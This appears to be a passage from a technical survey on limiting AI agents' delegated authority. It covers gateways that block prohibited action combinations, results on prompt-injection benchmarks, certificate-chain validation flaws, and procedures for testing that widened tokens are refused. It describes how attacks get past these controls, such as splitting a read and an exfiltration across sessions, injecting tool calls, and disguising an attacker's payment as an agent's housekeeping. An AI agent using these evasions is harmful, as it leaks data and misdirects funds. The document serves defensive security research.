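Muruaga's design keeps a history of the kinds of action agents have taken in a session. An operator lists prohibited combinations, such as reading confidential data and sending something outside the company, and a gateway refuses any action that would complete a listed combination. When an agent delegates, the child gets only the permissions found in both its own set and its parent's. The prohibited combinations from both sets apply to the child, so it can add prohibitions but not remove its parent's.

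An agent might evade a rule about two actions by adding a step, for example by copying a confidential file into an ordinary one and then sharing the copy. Muruaga therefore also allows rules about longer ordered sequences of actions. The gateway also checks that it can identify the agent, that the request belongs to the current task, that a person has approved any high-impact action, that it can record the action, and that the action fits the task declared at the start.

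Muruaga counts 3,154 test cases, some of which overlap. They include 99 delegation chains with two to eight delegations. All of these chains gave the expected result, with 23 permitted and 76 refused. Most of the other cases come from three public collections of attacks on agents that use tools.

In InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 attacks that did direct harm with a single permitted action. When Muruaga removed one prohibited pair from the list, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded. In Agent Security Bench, the gateway stopped 340 of 400 attacks. The other 60 succeeded because the test setup had classified two data-export tools as write tools.

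For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work after its first legitimate call, so the result did not depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack.

| Attack in AgentDojo | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting data or removing users | 38.6% | 4.0% |
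| Changing bookings, calendars or scheduled payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The protection reduced the share of user tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. The loss was largest in banking, where completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals. On an idle laptop, the check took 0.05 milliseconds at the median and 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, without network delays.

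Muruaga also ran Progent, a system that applies a policy to each tool call, on the AgentDojo settings available for it. No attack succeeded against either system, and agents completed 1.6 percentage points more of their tasks with Progent. This comparison gives no evidence that remembering earlier actions is better than a carefully written policy for each call. In a second comparison, a simplified imitation of SEAgent, a system that tracks sensitive information, let through 1.7% of InjecAgent's data thefts and 60% of the attacks in Agent Security Bench. Muruaga warns that the real SEAgent might do better.

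No data theft succeeded in these tests, but Muruaga had written the prohibited combinations separately for each collection and corrected unworkable rules before the final runs. The tests therefore show that a gateway can enforce such rules, but not that an operator would think of the right ones for a new system. Muruaga also designed attacks against the gateway, which blocked 23 of 24 variants. The successful one read the data in one session and sent it in another, where the gateway had no record of the reading.

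### Authority to perform and authority to cause

An agent can have several valid sources of authority at once, and the current state does not show which one it should use for a particular request. For example, the payment agent has both a token for supplier A and a standing bank login. In *Proof-of-Continuity*, Gallo (2026) proposes that the enforcement point consider which request caused the action.

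Gallo distinguishes authority to perform an action from authority to cause it. The finance manager cannot operate the banking system and so has no authority to perform a transfer, but has authority to cause one by asking the payment company to pay supplier A. The payment company then rightly uses its own access to the bank. In Hardy's accident, the compiler could write its usage statistics on its own authority because that was its own task. It should not have overwritten the billing file, because the user who caused that action had no authority to cause it.

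In Gallo's model, a request starts with the set of actions that its originator may cause. Each step must obey the rule of non-expansion and prove that it continues the step before it. If the manager's request covers only supplier A, a payment to supplier C is not a valid continuation. The agent's bank login would permit that payment, but the login did not come from this request.

Gallo also proves that a system cannot combine three properties: decisions that ignore what caused an action, agents that have their own authority in addition to a request's, and protection against confused deputies. Suppose the payment agent has its own right to pay supplier C. If the system checks only for that right, it must give the same answer whether or not the person behind the request was entitled to the payment. Gallo gives up the first property because companies need services with their own authority.

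Bucci and colleagues describe a real system that signed the permission and the request as separate documents without linking them. An attacker attached a different request to a valid permission. The operators fixed this by putting one signature over both documents.

Gallo presents a theory without an implementation. It assumes that each step can prove its connection to the previous one, and it leaves open how revocation works and what happens when a task splits among several agents. An attacker might also persuade the payment agent to treat a payment to supplier C as its own housekeeping, which would start a new chain with the agent's full authority. Gallo leaves it to the enforcement software to recognise this, which requires deciding whether an action belongs to the user's request or to the agent's own work. That decision is the main difficulty in the confused deputy problem, and the theorem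 does not solve it.

### Shared state and availability

A check that uses current state is reliable only if the record it consults is up to date. In Muruaga's design, one agent might read a confidential file just as another sends an email. If the gateway checked both actions before recording either, it would allow both. The gateway therefore has to process such checks one at a time, which could slow down a system with many agents. Muruaga measured the delay only for single requests.

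Sharing records is harder still between companies. The purchasing company knows which files its agents have read, while an outside payment company knows which payments those agents have made. Neither can recognise a harmful combination of reads and payments unless they exchange records, which would reveal a lot about how each company works.

All these designs also refuse legitimate actions when a record is unavailable. Khan and Syed's model refuses if a required report is missing or old, Muruaga's gateway refuses if it cannot store evidence, and Zhu and Wang's design may keep money locked indefinitely. A malicious agent can exploit this locking by reserving its whole budget and never completing a payment. Bucci and colleagues accept that some systems should continue when a check fails, for example to give emergency access, but only if the designers have justified the exception in advance.

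The additional software creates its own risks. Zhu and Wang's guarantee depends on a gateway that can enforce a maximum charge, give reliable evidence of each result and control every route to a payment. An agent with a direct bank login could bypass both the gateway and the budget. An agent with similar direct access could also bypass DelegateGuard or Muruaga's gateway.

### Policies that depend on purpose

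These systems compare an agent's action with a purpose that somebody has written down, so they don't have to judge what the agent intends. DelegateGuard's purposes are names in a hierarchy, so formatting a contract summary falls under summarising a contract. An agent that claims a false purpose gains little, because the limits on data and destinations still apply. No attack that relied on such a claim succeeded.

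Purpose matters more in Muruaga's design, which relies on the declared task to catch harmful actions that break no rule about combinations. In 14 of the 18 attacks that succeeded in the AgentDojo tests, the attacker's action was the same kind as the user's task. For example, when a user had asked for a calendar event, the gateway could not distinguish it from a different event requested by an attacker. A more detailed declaration would stop some of these attacks, but agents often discover what they need only while they work. Whoever declares the task therefore has to choose between a narrow description that blocks legitimate steps and a broad one that permits attacks.

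### Where this view fits with chains and servers

A token chain can set the upper limit, D, and a check when the agent acts can reduce it to E(t). A company needs to check both the chain and the action, because the two checks detect different faults. Checking the chain finds an €800 child token under a €500 parent, even if nothing has changed since the server issued them. Checking the action can find a cancelled task, a spent budget or a prohibited combination, none of which makes a token wider than its parent.

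Exclusive credits also fit reasonably well with offline delegation, because an agent can spend its share without asking the authorization server. For most other kinds of state, checking the current value conflicts with offline delegation. Niyikiza designed AATs so that an enforcement point could decide without contacting another service, and each request for current state brings back the delay and dependence the design avoids. A stored list of cancelled tokens is a workable compromise if the company can tolerate a delay of a few minutes, but two services relying on stored balances could spend the same money before either received an update.

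An authorization server is a natural place to keep this state, but only if it takes part in actions as well as delegations. Sweeney's server carries out every action for the agents, so it could count payments and record which files an agent has read. A server that only exchanges tokens can record what it has permitted, but not what the agents have done.

Khan and Syed's proposal also conflicts directly with the standard for token exchange. They would restrict the payment agent because of a problem with the purchasing agent above it, but the standard, by Jones and colleagues, does not allow a service to base its decision on earlier actors in a token's "act" entries. A company that wanted to follow both would have to keep a separate record of the delegation and use that record to apply the restriction.

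Finally, checking current state makes a refusal harder to interpret. With a token chain alone, the same request under the same valid token should get the same answer throughout the validity window. If the enforcement point also checks current state, it might refuse the request at 09:15 and permit it at 09:20. A tester who presents a widened token therefore has to make sure every other condition would allow the action, since an outdated record could also cause the refusal.

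## What happened when certificate software left the same rule untested

Browsers and other programs have to enforce a similar rule for website certificates. A certificate authority (CA) signs each certificate, which links a website's address to a public key. A CA can also let another organisation issue certificates, within limits. A browser therefore receives a chain of certificates that runs from a root CA it already trusts, through any intermediate CAs, to the website's certificate, called the leaf. The certificates use the X.509 format, and the IETF publishes rules for checking them.

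### The limits on a certificate authority

If issuing a certificate is the action, the limits correspond fairly closely to those in an agent's token.

| Question | Field in the certificate | Closest limit in an agent token |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sign certificates? | the yes-or-no CA value in "basic constraints" | action class |
| For which names? | name constraints | target |
| For which uses? | key usage and extended key usage | parameters |
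| For how long? | not-before and not-after times | validity window |
| How many more intermediate CAs may follow? | path length, also in "basic constraints" | maximum depth |

Certificates do not follow the non-expansion rule exactly for names and dates. An intermediate CA may claim more names than its parent allows, and the chain is still valid if the leaf uses none of the extra names. According to a comment in the tests for the Go programming language, whose standard library checks certificates, name constraints apply to names and not to other constraints. Software compares each certificate's dates with the current time, not with its parent's dates. The extra authority has no effect as long as the software applies the limits of every certificate in the chain, much as it must with macaroons.

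### The Internet Explorer flaw of 2002

*IE SSL Vulnerability* (Benham, 5 August 2002) described how the owner of one website could impersonate any other, using Benham's own site, www.thoughtcrime.org, as the example.

1. VeriSign, a CA that browsers trust, signs an ordinary certificate for www.thoughtcrime.org.
2. The site's owner creates a certificate for www.amazon.com and signs it with the private key of the ordinary certificate.
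3. The owner intercepts a visitor's connection to Amazon and sends the browser both certificates.
4. Internet Explorer confirms that VeriSign signed the first certificate, that the first certificate's key signed the second, and that the second names www.amazon.com.
5. The browser should now check the basic constraints of the first certificate, which does not permit its holder to act as a CA. Internet Explorer skips this check and opens the connection without a warning.

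Every signature in Benham's chain was genuine. The equivalent in the payment example would be the payment agent, which may not delegate at all, signing a token that lets another agent pay any supplier, and the enforcement point accepting it.

Versions 5 and 5.5 ignored the field. Version 6 refused the chain if the field in the ordinary certificate was set to "not a CA" and marked critical, but accepted it if the field was missing. VeriSign usually left the field out, so an attacker only needed a VeriSign certificate. Netscape 4 and Mozilla did not have the flaw.

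The flaw was in CryptoAPI, a part of Windows that many programs used to check certificates. Microsoft (2002) acknowledged that an attacker could also forge signatures on emails or pose as another user on systems that used certificates for login. Some of Microsoft's Macintosh programs had the same flaw in separate code. Microsoft pointed out that an attacker would have to redirect the victim's connection and that a careful user could notice the strange certificate chain, but the software still accepted certificates that nobody had authorised.

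The flaw was also hard to fix. Microsoft's first patch, in September, made Windows reject a certificate that Microsoft used to approve device drivers, so some customers could not install new hardware. In November, a second patch corrected this and closed a newly discovered variant of the flaw. A year later, Microsoft issued another patch because installing an Internet Explorer update on some Windows 2000 computers could remove the fix.

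### The same flaw in iOS

In July 2011, Trustwave's *iOS SSL Implementation Does Not Validate Certificate Chain* (2011) reported that Apple's iPhone and iPad software did not check basic constraints either. The holder of an ordinary certificate could again sign one for another site. Trustwave called the flaw essentially the same as the one in Internet Explorer nine years earlier. Paul Kehrer of Trustwave reported it to Apple, and Gregor Kopf of Recurity Labs found it independently. Recurity Labs' *CVE-2011-0228 iOS certificate chain validation issue in handling of X.509 certificates* (2011) attributes the flaw's discovery to a project for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 4.3.5 and 4.2.10.

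Even then, the mistake came back in a 2021 vulnerability in OpenSSL, the most widely used certificate library. Some configurations accepted chains in which a certificate without CA status had signed another, as Trail of Bits recounts in *We build X.509 chains so you don’t have to* (2024).

### Why valid certificates could not reveal it

The faulty software accepted any certificate chain that passed every check other than basic constraints, which it did not check. It therefore gave a wrong answer only when a chain failed the basic constraints check and passed all the others. Valid chains pass every check, so a developer could test any number of them without finding the fault. Ordinary browsing would not expose it either, because honest websites do not sign certificates for other people's sites.

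A test with an invalid chain could also miss the fault. If a tester had presented a forged Amazon certificate that had also expired, Internet Explorer would have flagged the date, and the tester would not have discovered the missing check.

Developers' own tests consisted mostly of valid certificates. *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) reports how many test certificates came with six libraries. NSS, which Firefox uses, had 64; GnuTLS had 51, OpenSSL 44, PolarSSL 18, and CyaSSL and MatrixSSL nine each. Most of these certificates differed only in details such as the signature method or key length. Three of the libraries in the study, including MatrixSSL, had passed the US government's certification for cryptographic software, but MatrixSSL ignored several limits on CAs.

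### NIST's fixed cases

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started work on a public test suite with two companies in autumn 2000, almost two years before Benham's report. The suite covered part of the IETF's rules, and a later one covered more. Each NIST test supplies certificates, a trusted starting point, a list of revoked certificates and the expected result, so a developer can test one program without comparing it with another. But the public suites did not keep the 2011 flaw out of iOS. A suite helps only if developers run it before each release and act on the failures.

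### Frankencerts

A test suite can contain only so many unusual combinations if people write each case and its answer by hand. Brubaker and colleagues did neither by hand. They collected 243,246 different certificates by scanning the internet, then assembled new ones, which they called frankencerts, from random parts of those. One might take its dates from a bank's certificate and its permitted uses from a router's. The generator added up to ten optional fields and sometimes changed whether a field was critical. It signed each frankencert with a key that all the tested programs trusted, so a program could not refuse one because of a bad signature.

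Brubaker and colleagues presented 8,127,600 frankencerts to several libraries and browsers and looked for disagreements, a method called differential testing. If one program accepts a certificate and another rejects it, at least one of them is probably wrong, so testers don't need to know the right answer beforehand. The programs disagreed in 208 distinct ways, which the researchers traced to 15 causes by reading the source code.

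The table shows invalid certificates that at least one library accepted.

| Limit | What was wrong | Libraries that accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sign | an intermediate certificate in the old version 1 format, which has no CA field | GnuTLS, MatrixSSL |
| Path length | a new intermediate CA below one that could not create any | MatrixSSL |
| Names | a website outside the names permitted to its CA | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
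| Uses | a certificate not meant for web servers | PolarSSL, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |
| Time | a certificate that was not yet valid | PolarSSL |
| Unknown limit | a critical field that the library did not recognise | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL |

OpenSSL, NSS, two Java libraries and the browsers refused all six. A ninth library, cryptlib, was not included because it did not check chains at all. Its code had only a comment where the check should have been, explaining why the check was off.

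The GnuTLS fault with version 1 certificates shows that reading the code may not be enough either. The developers meant to accept such certificates only as trusted roots, so their code switched off the setting that allowed version 1 before checking the rest of the chain, and a comment explained why. But the checking function used a different setting and still accepted them. An ordinary website with a version 1 certificate from one of those roots could issue certificates for any other site. All of GnuTLS's test certificates were version 3, and no chain in the collected certificates would have triggered the fault. Of the 16 problems Brubaker and colleagues list, 12 required certificates that were not in their collection.

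Differential testing can't find a mistake that every program makes. It can also miss a program that refuses a bad certificate for the wrong reason, so Brubaker and colleagues compared error messages too. When an expired certificate also came from an untrusted issuer, NSS reported only the expiry. Users often ignore that warning, and several browsers let them continue to a site that could have been an impostor's.

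### BetterTLS

Netflix wanted an internal certificate authority that could issue certificates only for Netflix's own addresses, and needed to know whether browsers would enforce that limit. In 2017, it published BetterTLS, which generates certificates for every combination of a set of choices, including which of two fields holds the website's name, whether that name is a domain name or a numerical address, and whether the constraint permits or excludes it. By July 2020, the generator produced 3,645 numbered certificates.

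In the tests, some programs checked the name in one field against the constraints but then accepted an unchecked name from the other field. Others accepted a certificate with a forbidden name because it also had a permitted one. The latest results on the project's site, from December 2021, include a version of curl, a common download tool, that let a numerical address bypass the constraints. Several other programs made the opposite mistake and rejected valid certificates.

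A second group of tests, added in October 2021, checks whether a program can find a valid chain when some of the available certificates are invalid. The invalid certificates include some with no basic constraints and some explicitly marked as not for a CA, so the tests cover the faults of 2002 and 2011. The test suite skips tests for features that a program doesn't support. In a sample run in Netflix's *BetterTLS* repository, curl passed 20 tests, skipped 61 and failed none. The lack of failures is weak evidence that curl handles these cases correctly, because three quarters of the tests did not run.

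### x509-limbo

The security firm Trail of Bits built the x509-limbo test suite while writing a new certificate checker for Python. The idea came from Alex Gaynor and Paul Kehrer, who had reported the iOS flaw. Each case consists of trusted roots, intermediate certificates, a leaf certificate, an expected result and any extra conditions (Woodruff, 2024, *Implementing X.509 path validation for Python*). All the cases are in one file, so developers can write a short program to run them against their own library. The suite also includes the BetterTLS cases.

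The test suite soon revealed differences between Go, OpenSSL and two Rust libraries. Woodruff reports that most implementations had at least one bug in name constraints, and most handled path length incorrectly when a CA had issued a certificate to itself. A long chain also exposed a memory error in GnuTLS. The new Python checker had bugs that the suite had missed, including one in how it handled unknown name constraints. The developers added a test case for each bug, and these cases exposed bugs in other libraries.

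The most recent detailed results come from Go, whose *crypto/tls* tests used to include BetterTLS. Go passed every BetterTLS case when the developers added them. In 2026, the developers replaced BetterTLS with x509-limbo, and Go's *x509limbo* (2026) package uses the suite's 22 May version. The accompanying list of exceptions (Go, 2026) contains 48 cases that Go accepts but should refuse according to the suite, and four that it refuses but should accept. None of the 48 lets an ordinary certificate act as an intermediate CA.

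The developers marked seven of the 48 for possible correction and gave reasons for the rest. For example, they once enforced the limit on serial number length but stopped because it broke too many private systems. One of the four refusals is also deliberate. The IETF's rules don't count certificates that a CA issues to itself toward the path length, and Go's developers consider this exemption a weakness. Listing the known differences lets the tests catch any new ones, according to Go's *crypto/internal/cryptotest*.

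### What carries over to agent tokens

The main lesson for agents is that a test for non-expansion has to present a token that is valid in every respect except one and confirm that the enforcement point refuses it. Testers also need valid tokens, because a stricter check can block legitimate work, as Microsoft's first patch did. A later update removed one patch, which is a reason to repeat the tests after every change, including changes to software that seems unrelated.

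Other advantages of certificates are harder to reproduce. Every X.509 library is supposed to give the same answer to the same chain, so everyone can use a test case that one group writes. Woodruff estimates that 75% of the world runs on OpenSSL and its descendants, so correcting a few libraries protects very many programs. Agent tools differ between companies. A shared suite could check that a limit of €800 fails under one of €500, because a format such as AAT fixes how to compare two ranges. But each company has to write its own cases for behavior specific to its tools, such as a "manage" permission that includes deleting records or a payment tool that treats a negative amount as a collection.

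Differential testing has the same problem, because it needs at least two programs that should agree, and a company with a single enforcement point has only one. Comparing two independent implementations of AAT could test their comparison rules, but not the company's own tools. Strenzke (2018), in *Revisiting the X.509 Certification Path Validation*, notes that even for certificates, it is not straightforward to generate altered test data that meets a particular application's requirements. Most of the important limits on agent tokens are specific to the application.

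Testers also can't copy the expected results from certificate suites. A CA that claims too many names does not make a chain invalid until a leaf certificate uses one of the extra names. Under that rule, an enforcement point could accept the €800 token for a payment of €400, although Niyikiza's and Hassan's formats require it to refuse the whole chain. Certificate developers have had to tolerate some invalid certificates because too many websites and private systems already depend on them. Agent token formats are new enough that developers can still refuse invalid tokens from the start.

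## How to test that a widened token is refused

A refusal test needs two child tokens, one valid and one widened, that differ in one limit. If the enforcement point accepts the valid token and refuses an action that only the widened token allows, the raised limit is the most likely reason.

The tests below use the payment example, with a minimum of €0 per payment added to both tokens. The parent permits up to €500 for suppliers A and B until 10:00, and the valid child permits up to €200 for supplier A until 09:30. The tester should control every supplier's account, because a faulty system will make real payments to it.

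### The one-change test

1. Make the valid child token. Have the payment agent pay supplier A €150 at 09:15, and check that the money arrives.
2. Copy the child token and change one limit so that it exceeds the parent's, for example by raising €200 to €800.
3. Give the copy a new identifier and sign it with the purchasing agent's private key, which is the key a real delegation would use.
4. Choose an action that the widened child permits and its parent does not, such as a payment of €600 to supplier A. Sign a new proof of possession for it with the payment agent's key.
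5. Present the chain and the proof, and record the reply.
6. Find out which check caused the refusal.
7. Check that no money has left the account, and check again after the longest delay with which the system normally sends payments.
8. Repeat the €150 payment with the valid child and a new proof, and check that the enforcement point still permits it.

In the notation for sets of actions, the action *a* in step 4 must satisfy

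a ∈ A(child) and a ∉ A(parent)

The system would refuse an action outside A(child) because the child token doesn't allow it, and may correctly permit an action inside A(parent) if it reduces a widened token to the parent's authority instead of rejecting it.

Step 8 matters when the tester runs a series of tests. If the enforcement point crashed or locked out the payment agent after receiving the widened token, every later refusal in the series would be meaningless.

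Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, publishes a reference implementation of its tokens, and one of its cancellation tests follows most of this pattern. The test checks that the software accepts a token, then adds the token to a list of cancelled ones and presents it again. The test passes only if the second attempt produces the specific error for a cancelled token, with the right identifier.

### What each control rules out

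A refusal has many possible causes, and each control removes one of them.

| Control | What a refusal might show without it |
|---|---|
| An accepted payment before and after | the system refuses everything |
| A correct signature on the widened child | the signature check works |
| A new proof of possession for each attempt | the system recognises repeated requests |
| An action inside the widened child | the child's own limits work |
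| Only one widened limit | some check works, but not which one |
| A known supplier and enough money | the payment could never have succeeded |

Testers can easily get the signature wrong. If they change €200 to €800 in a signed token and send it, the signature no longer matches the contents, and the enforcement point refuses the token before comparing any limits. Niyikiza's algorithm verifies a child token's signature first, then its depth and times, then its tools and limits. An error in the signature, depth or times therefore gets the token refused before its tools and limits are checked.

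Dates can cause the same trouble. The fixed examples in Tenuo's test code are dated January 2024, and the code defines a second set of dates, in January 2030, for tests that use a live verifier. An enforcement point that followed the AAT rules would refuse tokens with either set of dates today, because the 2024 tokens have expired and the 2030 tokens have an issue time too far in the future. A tester who reuses published examples should therefore update the times and sign the tokens again.

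The same test code generates each private key from a published seed, such as 32 bytes that all equal 1, so that other developers can reproduce the tokens exactly. Anyone can compute those keys, so no production system should trust them.

A test in clasp-caps, a software library for capability tokens, shows why each test should widen only one limit. The parent token permits `read:/lights/**`, and the test requests a child token with `admin:/**`, which widens both the action, from read to admin, and the target, from the lights to everything. The test passes if clasp-caps refuses the request, but it would also pass if the library compared only actions or only targets. Separate tests for `admin:/lights/**` and `read:/**` would show which comparison was missing.

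Even a careful one-change test can have a hidden cause. The payment service might have its own maximum of €500 for this account, and would then refuse the €600 payment although nobody had compared the tokens. The tester can rule this out by changing the parent and leaving the child's limits alone:

| Parent's maximum | Child's maximum | Attempted payment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | €800 | €600 | refuse |
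| €1,000 | €800 | €600 | permit |

The payment, the supplier and the child's limits are the same in both rows, so only the parent's limit can explain a different result. This control requires a test authorization server that will issue the €1,000 root. The tester also has to put the new root's fingerprint in the child and sign the child again.

### The reason for a refusal

In Niyikiza's algorithm, every failed check results in "DENY", and the draft defines no codes for the reasons. A tester who sees only the reply cannot tell whether the token was refused because of a widened limit or a wrong clock. The enforcement point's log should record which check failed, even if the agent receives only a general refusal.

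Some tests also check the reason for a refusal. A test file in BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library, lists the expected error for every certificate in a chain. For one chain, the library must report that neither the leaf nor the intermediate certificate permits use by a client. The clasp-caps test requires the error message to mention attenuation or a subset. According to Tenuo's documentation, its later version 0.3.5 has a function that reports why the software would deny a given call.

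Tests that match the wording of an error are fragile. One test in Tenuo's suite presents a token of an unknown type and accepts any error containing one of four phrases, including "unknown" and "variant", because the wording depends on another library. The test could therefore pass on an unrelated error that contains a word as general as "unknown". Tests would be more reliable if each check returned a fixed error code.

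If the enforcement point gives no reason for a refusal and the tester cannot read its log, the two payments of €600 are the best substitute. They show that the result depends on the parent's limit, although they do not identify which check failed.

### The absence of an effect

An enforcement point can return a refusal and still let the payment through. The software may send the payment while the check is still running, or put it in a queue that nobody clears after the refusal. The tester should therefore check the account, the queue and the supplier's side instead of relying on the reply. In a test environment, the tester can replace the payment service with a stand-in that records every request, then confirm that the record contains no request for €600.

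Tenuo 0.3.5 can set up a coding assistant to generate what the documentation calls "deny-before-effect tests". It also contains two components with similar purposes, one that enforces its decision and one that only assesses a call and reports the result. A developer might connect the second by mistake, for example after using it to try out a policy. The component would then report the right verdict for every widened token, but the tool would still carry out the action, and only a test that checks whether the action happened would reveal the error.

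### Tests for the payment example

Each row below changes one limit of the child token and leaves the others within the parent's. Attempts take place at 09:15 unless the table gives another time. In the path test, the parent limits invoice reading to one folder.

| Change | Parent | Child | Attempted action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | suppliers A and B, €0–€500 | supplier A, €0–€200 | pay A €150 | permit |
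| Added action class | read invoices, pay | pay, change bank details | change A's bank details | refuse |
| New target | suppliers A and B | suppliers A and C | pay C €150 | refuse |
| Wildcard target | suppliers A and B | any supplier | pay C €150 | refuse |
| Path trick | files in /invoices/2026/ | /invoices/2026/../../payroll.csv | read that file | refuse |
| Raised maximum | €0–€500 | €0–€800 | pay A €600 | refuse |
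| Missing maximum | €0–€500 | €0 or more | pay A €600 | refuse |
| Missing minimum | €0–€500 | €200 or less | pay A −€50 | refuse |
| Missing amount limit | limits on supplier and amount | limit on supplier only | depends on the format | refuse |
| Empty limits | limits on supplier and amount | no limits on payments | pay A €600 | refuse |
| Earlier start | from 09:00 | from 08:30 | pay A €150 at 08:45 | refuse |
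| Later end | until 10:00 | until 10:30 | pay A €150 at 10:15 | refuse |

Every kind of action needs its own accepted case. Before the path test, the tester should use a valid child token to read a permitted file, such as /invoices/2026/march.pdf. Otherwise, a refusal might mean only that the payment agent cannot reach the file server. No valid child of this parent can change bank details, so the accepted case for that action needs a second root token that permits it.

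A few more tests of names are worth adding to those in the table. Tenuo's list of attack tests includes lookalike characters and differences in letter case. For example, a child token might name a supplier with a Cyrillic letter that looks like the Latin "A". If the comparison treats the two letters as equal but the payment service does not, the agent could pay a different account under a familiar name.

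#### Missing limits

When a child token omits the amount limit, the action to test depends on what the omission means in that format. In Asor's format, it means there is no limit, so the tester should try a €600 payment. In an AAT, the same child permits only calls without an amount, so its own rules would reject a €600 payment even if nobody had compared the child with its parent.

The tester of an AAT system should therefore send a payment request with no amount, which the child token permits and the parent token forbids. This test matters because some payment tools treat a missing amount as an instruction to pay the whole balance.

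An AAT child with an empty map permits the €600 payment. The tester should keep supplier A as the payee, because a payment to supplier C would exceed the parent in two ways.

#### Start and end times

At 10:15, the child in the last row has not expired, but its parent has. An AAT enforcement point checks the root's expiry separately, so it refuses this payment even if the code that compares the two expiry times is missing. The tester therefore can't tell from this refusal whether that code exists.

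A second attempt at 09:15, when both tokens are within their windows, fills this gap. An AAT enforcement point must still refuse the chain because the child expires after its parent. A design that only applies the overlap of the two windows should allow the payment. When an authorization server issues the child and the agent presents it alone, the 10:15 attempt is the important one, because the payment service never receives the parent's expiry time.

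Testing a child token that starts before its parent takes similar care. The AAT check compares issue times, so the tester should give the child an earlier issue time than its parent's and present it once both tokens are valid. In formats with a separate start time, the tester should present the chain at 08:45.

A clock the tester can set saves a lot of waiting. Tenuo 0.3.5 includes one for tests, with a warning that developers should not use it in production. If the tester cannot change the enforcement point's clock, a parent token that lasts two minutes makes the same tests practical.

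### Values at the limit and just past it

If the parent token's limit is €500, almost any comparison will catch a child token that raises it to €800. Common programming mistakes, such as confusing "less than" with "less than or equal to", show up only at or near €500.

| Limit in the parent | Child to accept | Child to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| up to and including €500 | maximum of €500.00, for a payment of €500.00 | maximum of €500.01, for a payment of €500.01 |
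| below €500 | maximum below €500, for a payment of €499.99 | maximum of €500.00 inclusive, for a payment of €500.00 |
| ends at 10:00:00 | ends at 10:00:00 | ends at 10:00:01 |
| issued at 09:00:00 | issued at 09:00:00 | issued at 08:59:59 |
| one delegation | one child | a child of that child |

In the first row, code that rounded to whole euros would accept the €500.01 token, and code that required the child's limit to be strictly lower would wrongly refuse the €500.00 token. The step should be the smallest unit the service can handle, which is one cent here and might be one yen or one byte elsewhere.

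For the two time limits in an AAT, the tester should present the child token while both tokens are valid, as in the attempt at 09:15. For the depth limit, the tester should run one test in which the payment agent leaves the maximum at 1 in its own child token and another in which it raises the maximum to 2. An enforcement point that reads the maximum only from the last token would refuse the child token in the first test but wrongly accept it in the second.

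A separate pair of payments under the valid child, €200.00 and €200.01, tests whether the enforcement point applies the child's own limit. Both amounts are within the parent's authority, so these payments don't test whether a widened token is refused. They are still worth making because the software could correctly compare the child's limit with the parent's and then fail to enforce the child's limit.

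### Where the token is made and where it is used

A library or authorization server may refuse to make a widened token, as clasp-caps must to pass its test. This catches mistakes early, but it does not stop an attacker who holds the purchasing agent's private key, because the attacker can write and sign a token without the library.

To test the enforcement point, the tester has to bypass any interface that refuses to create a widened token. Tenuo explains that some of its attack tests work directly on the bytes and signatures because its Python interface exposes only safe operations. A tester who used only that interface might never produce a widened token to present, and might mistake the interface's error for evidence that the enforcement point was safe.

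To test where tokens are made, the tester requests an €800 child and expects either an error or a token for at most €500. To test where tokens are used, the tester builds the €800 child by hand, signs it and tries to pay €600. The tester should send this token in the format agents normally use, because an error in reading it could drop a limit that was present in memory. Niyikiza reports that Tenuo's tests check that constraints give the same result before and after encoding and decoding.

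If the authorization server issues every child token, the tester cannot sign one without the server's key, but can get a widened token from a test server with a deliberately loose policy. Under ordinary token exchange, the payment service will probably accept the widened token because the service has no parent token to compare it with. This would show that the authorization server's policy is the company's only check, so the tests of that policy need to be thorough. It would not show a fault in the payment service.

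### Each link of a three-token chain

Comparing only the last token with its parent, or only the last token with the root, is a faulty shortcut. Either one can look correct in a chain of two tokens, where it makes the same comparison as a full check.

A chain of three tokens requires a root that permits two delegations. Suppose the valid chain has limits of €500, €200 and €100, and a third agent holds the last token. The table shows whether each method would accept or refuse two widened chains.

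| Limits in order | Attempted payment | Every link compared | Last link only | Last token with root only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €500, €800, €700 | €600 | refuse | permit | refuse |
| €500, €200, €400 | €300 | refuse | refuse | permit |

Each chain exposes only one of the two shortcuts, so the tester needs both chains. In the first chain, the last token's limit has to be raised as well, because a €100 limit there would block the €600 payment by itself. In the second, the payment must exceed the middle token's limit but stay below the root's.

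Changing the middle token also changes its fingerprint. The tester must put the new fingerprint in the last token and sign that token again with the key of the middle token's holder. Otherwise, an AAT enforcement point will refuse the chain because the fingerprints don't match, and the refusal may not show that the check for widening works.

Tenuo's published chain is a convenient model for testing path limits. The root token covers every file under "/data/", the second covers "/data/reports/", and the third covers only "/data/reports/q3.pdf". The chain uses four different keys, one for the issuer and one for each holder. A tester could widen the second token to "/" or the third to "/data/salaries.pdf" and repeat the same two kinds of test.

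### Two respects at once

Once each single change leads to a refusal, the tester can combine them to find faults that no single change reveals. For example, code might skip the amount check when it finds a wildcard supplier, because a programmer assumed that a wildcard meant an unrestricted payment tool.

The five respects (action class, target, amount, start and end) form ten pairs, and three test actions are useful for most pairs. Suppose the child token permits payments of up to €800 to suppliers A and C. The tester should try to pay €150 to supplier C, €600 to supplier A and €600 to supplier C. The enforcement point should refuse all three, but a faulty one may refuse only the last, which exceeds both of the parent's limits.

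The tests should also include a child token that widens one of the parent's limits but makes another much narrower, such as one that permits up to €800 but lasts only one minute. Code that computes an overall risk score might accept this token because the shorter life offsets the larger amount in the score.

### When the checker itself fails

In these tests, the tester should attempt a legitimate action, such as paying supplier A €150, so that any refusal must come from the failure. The enforcement point might refuse a forbidden action for the usual reason, regardless of the failure.

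| Failure | How to cause it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown constraint type | put a constraint with an invented type in a root token | refuse |
| Missing parent | send the child without the root | refuse |
| Missing middle token | send only the first and third tokens | refuse |
| Excessive nesting | put constraints inside one another beyond the configured maximum | refuse |
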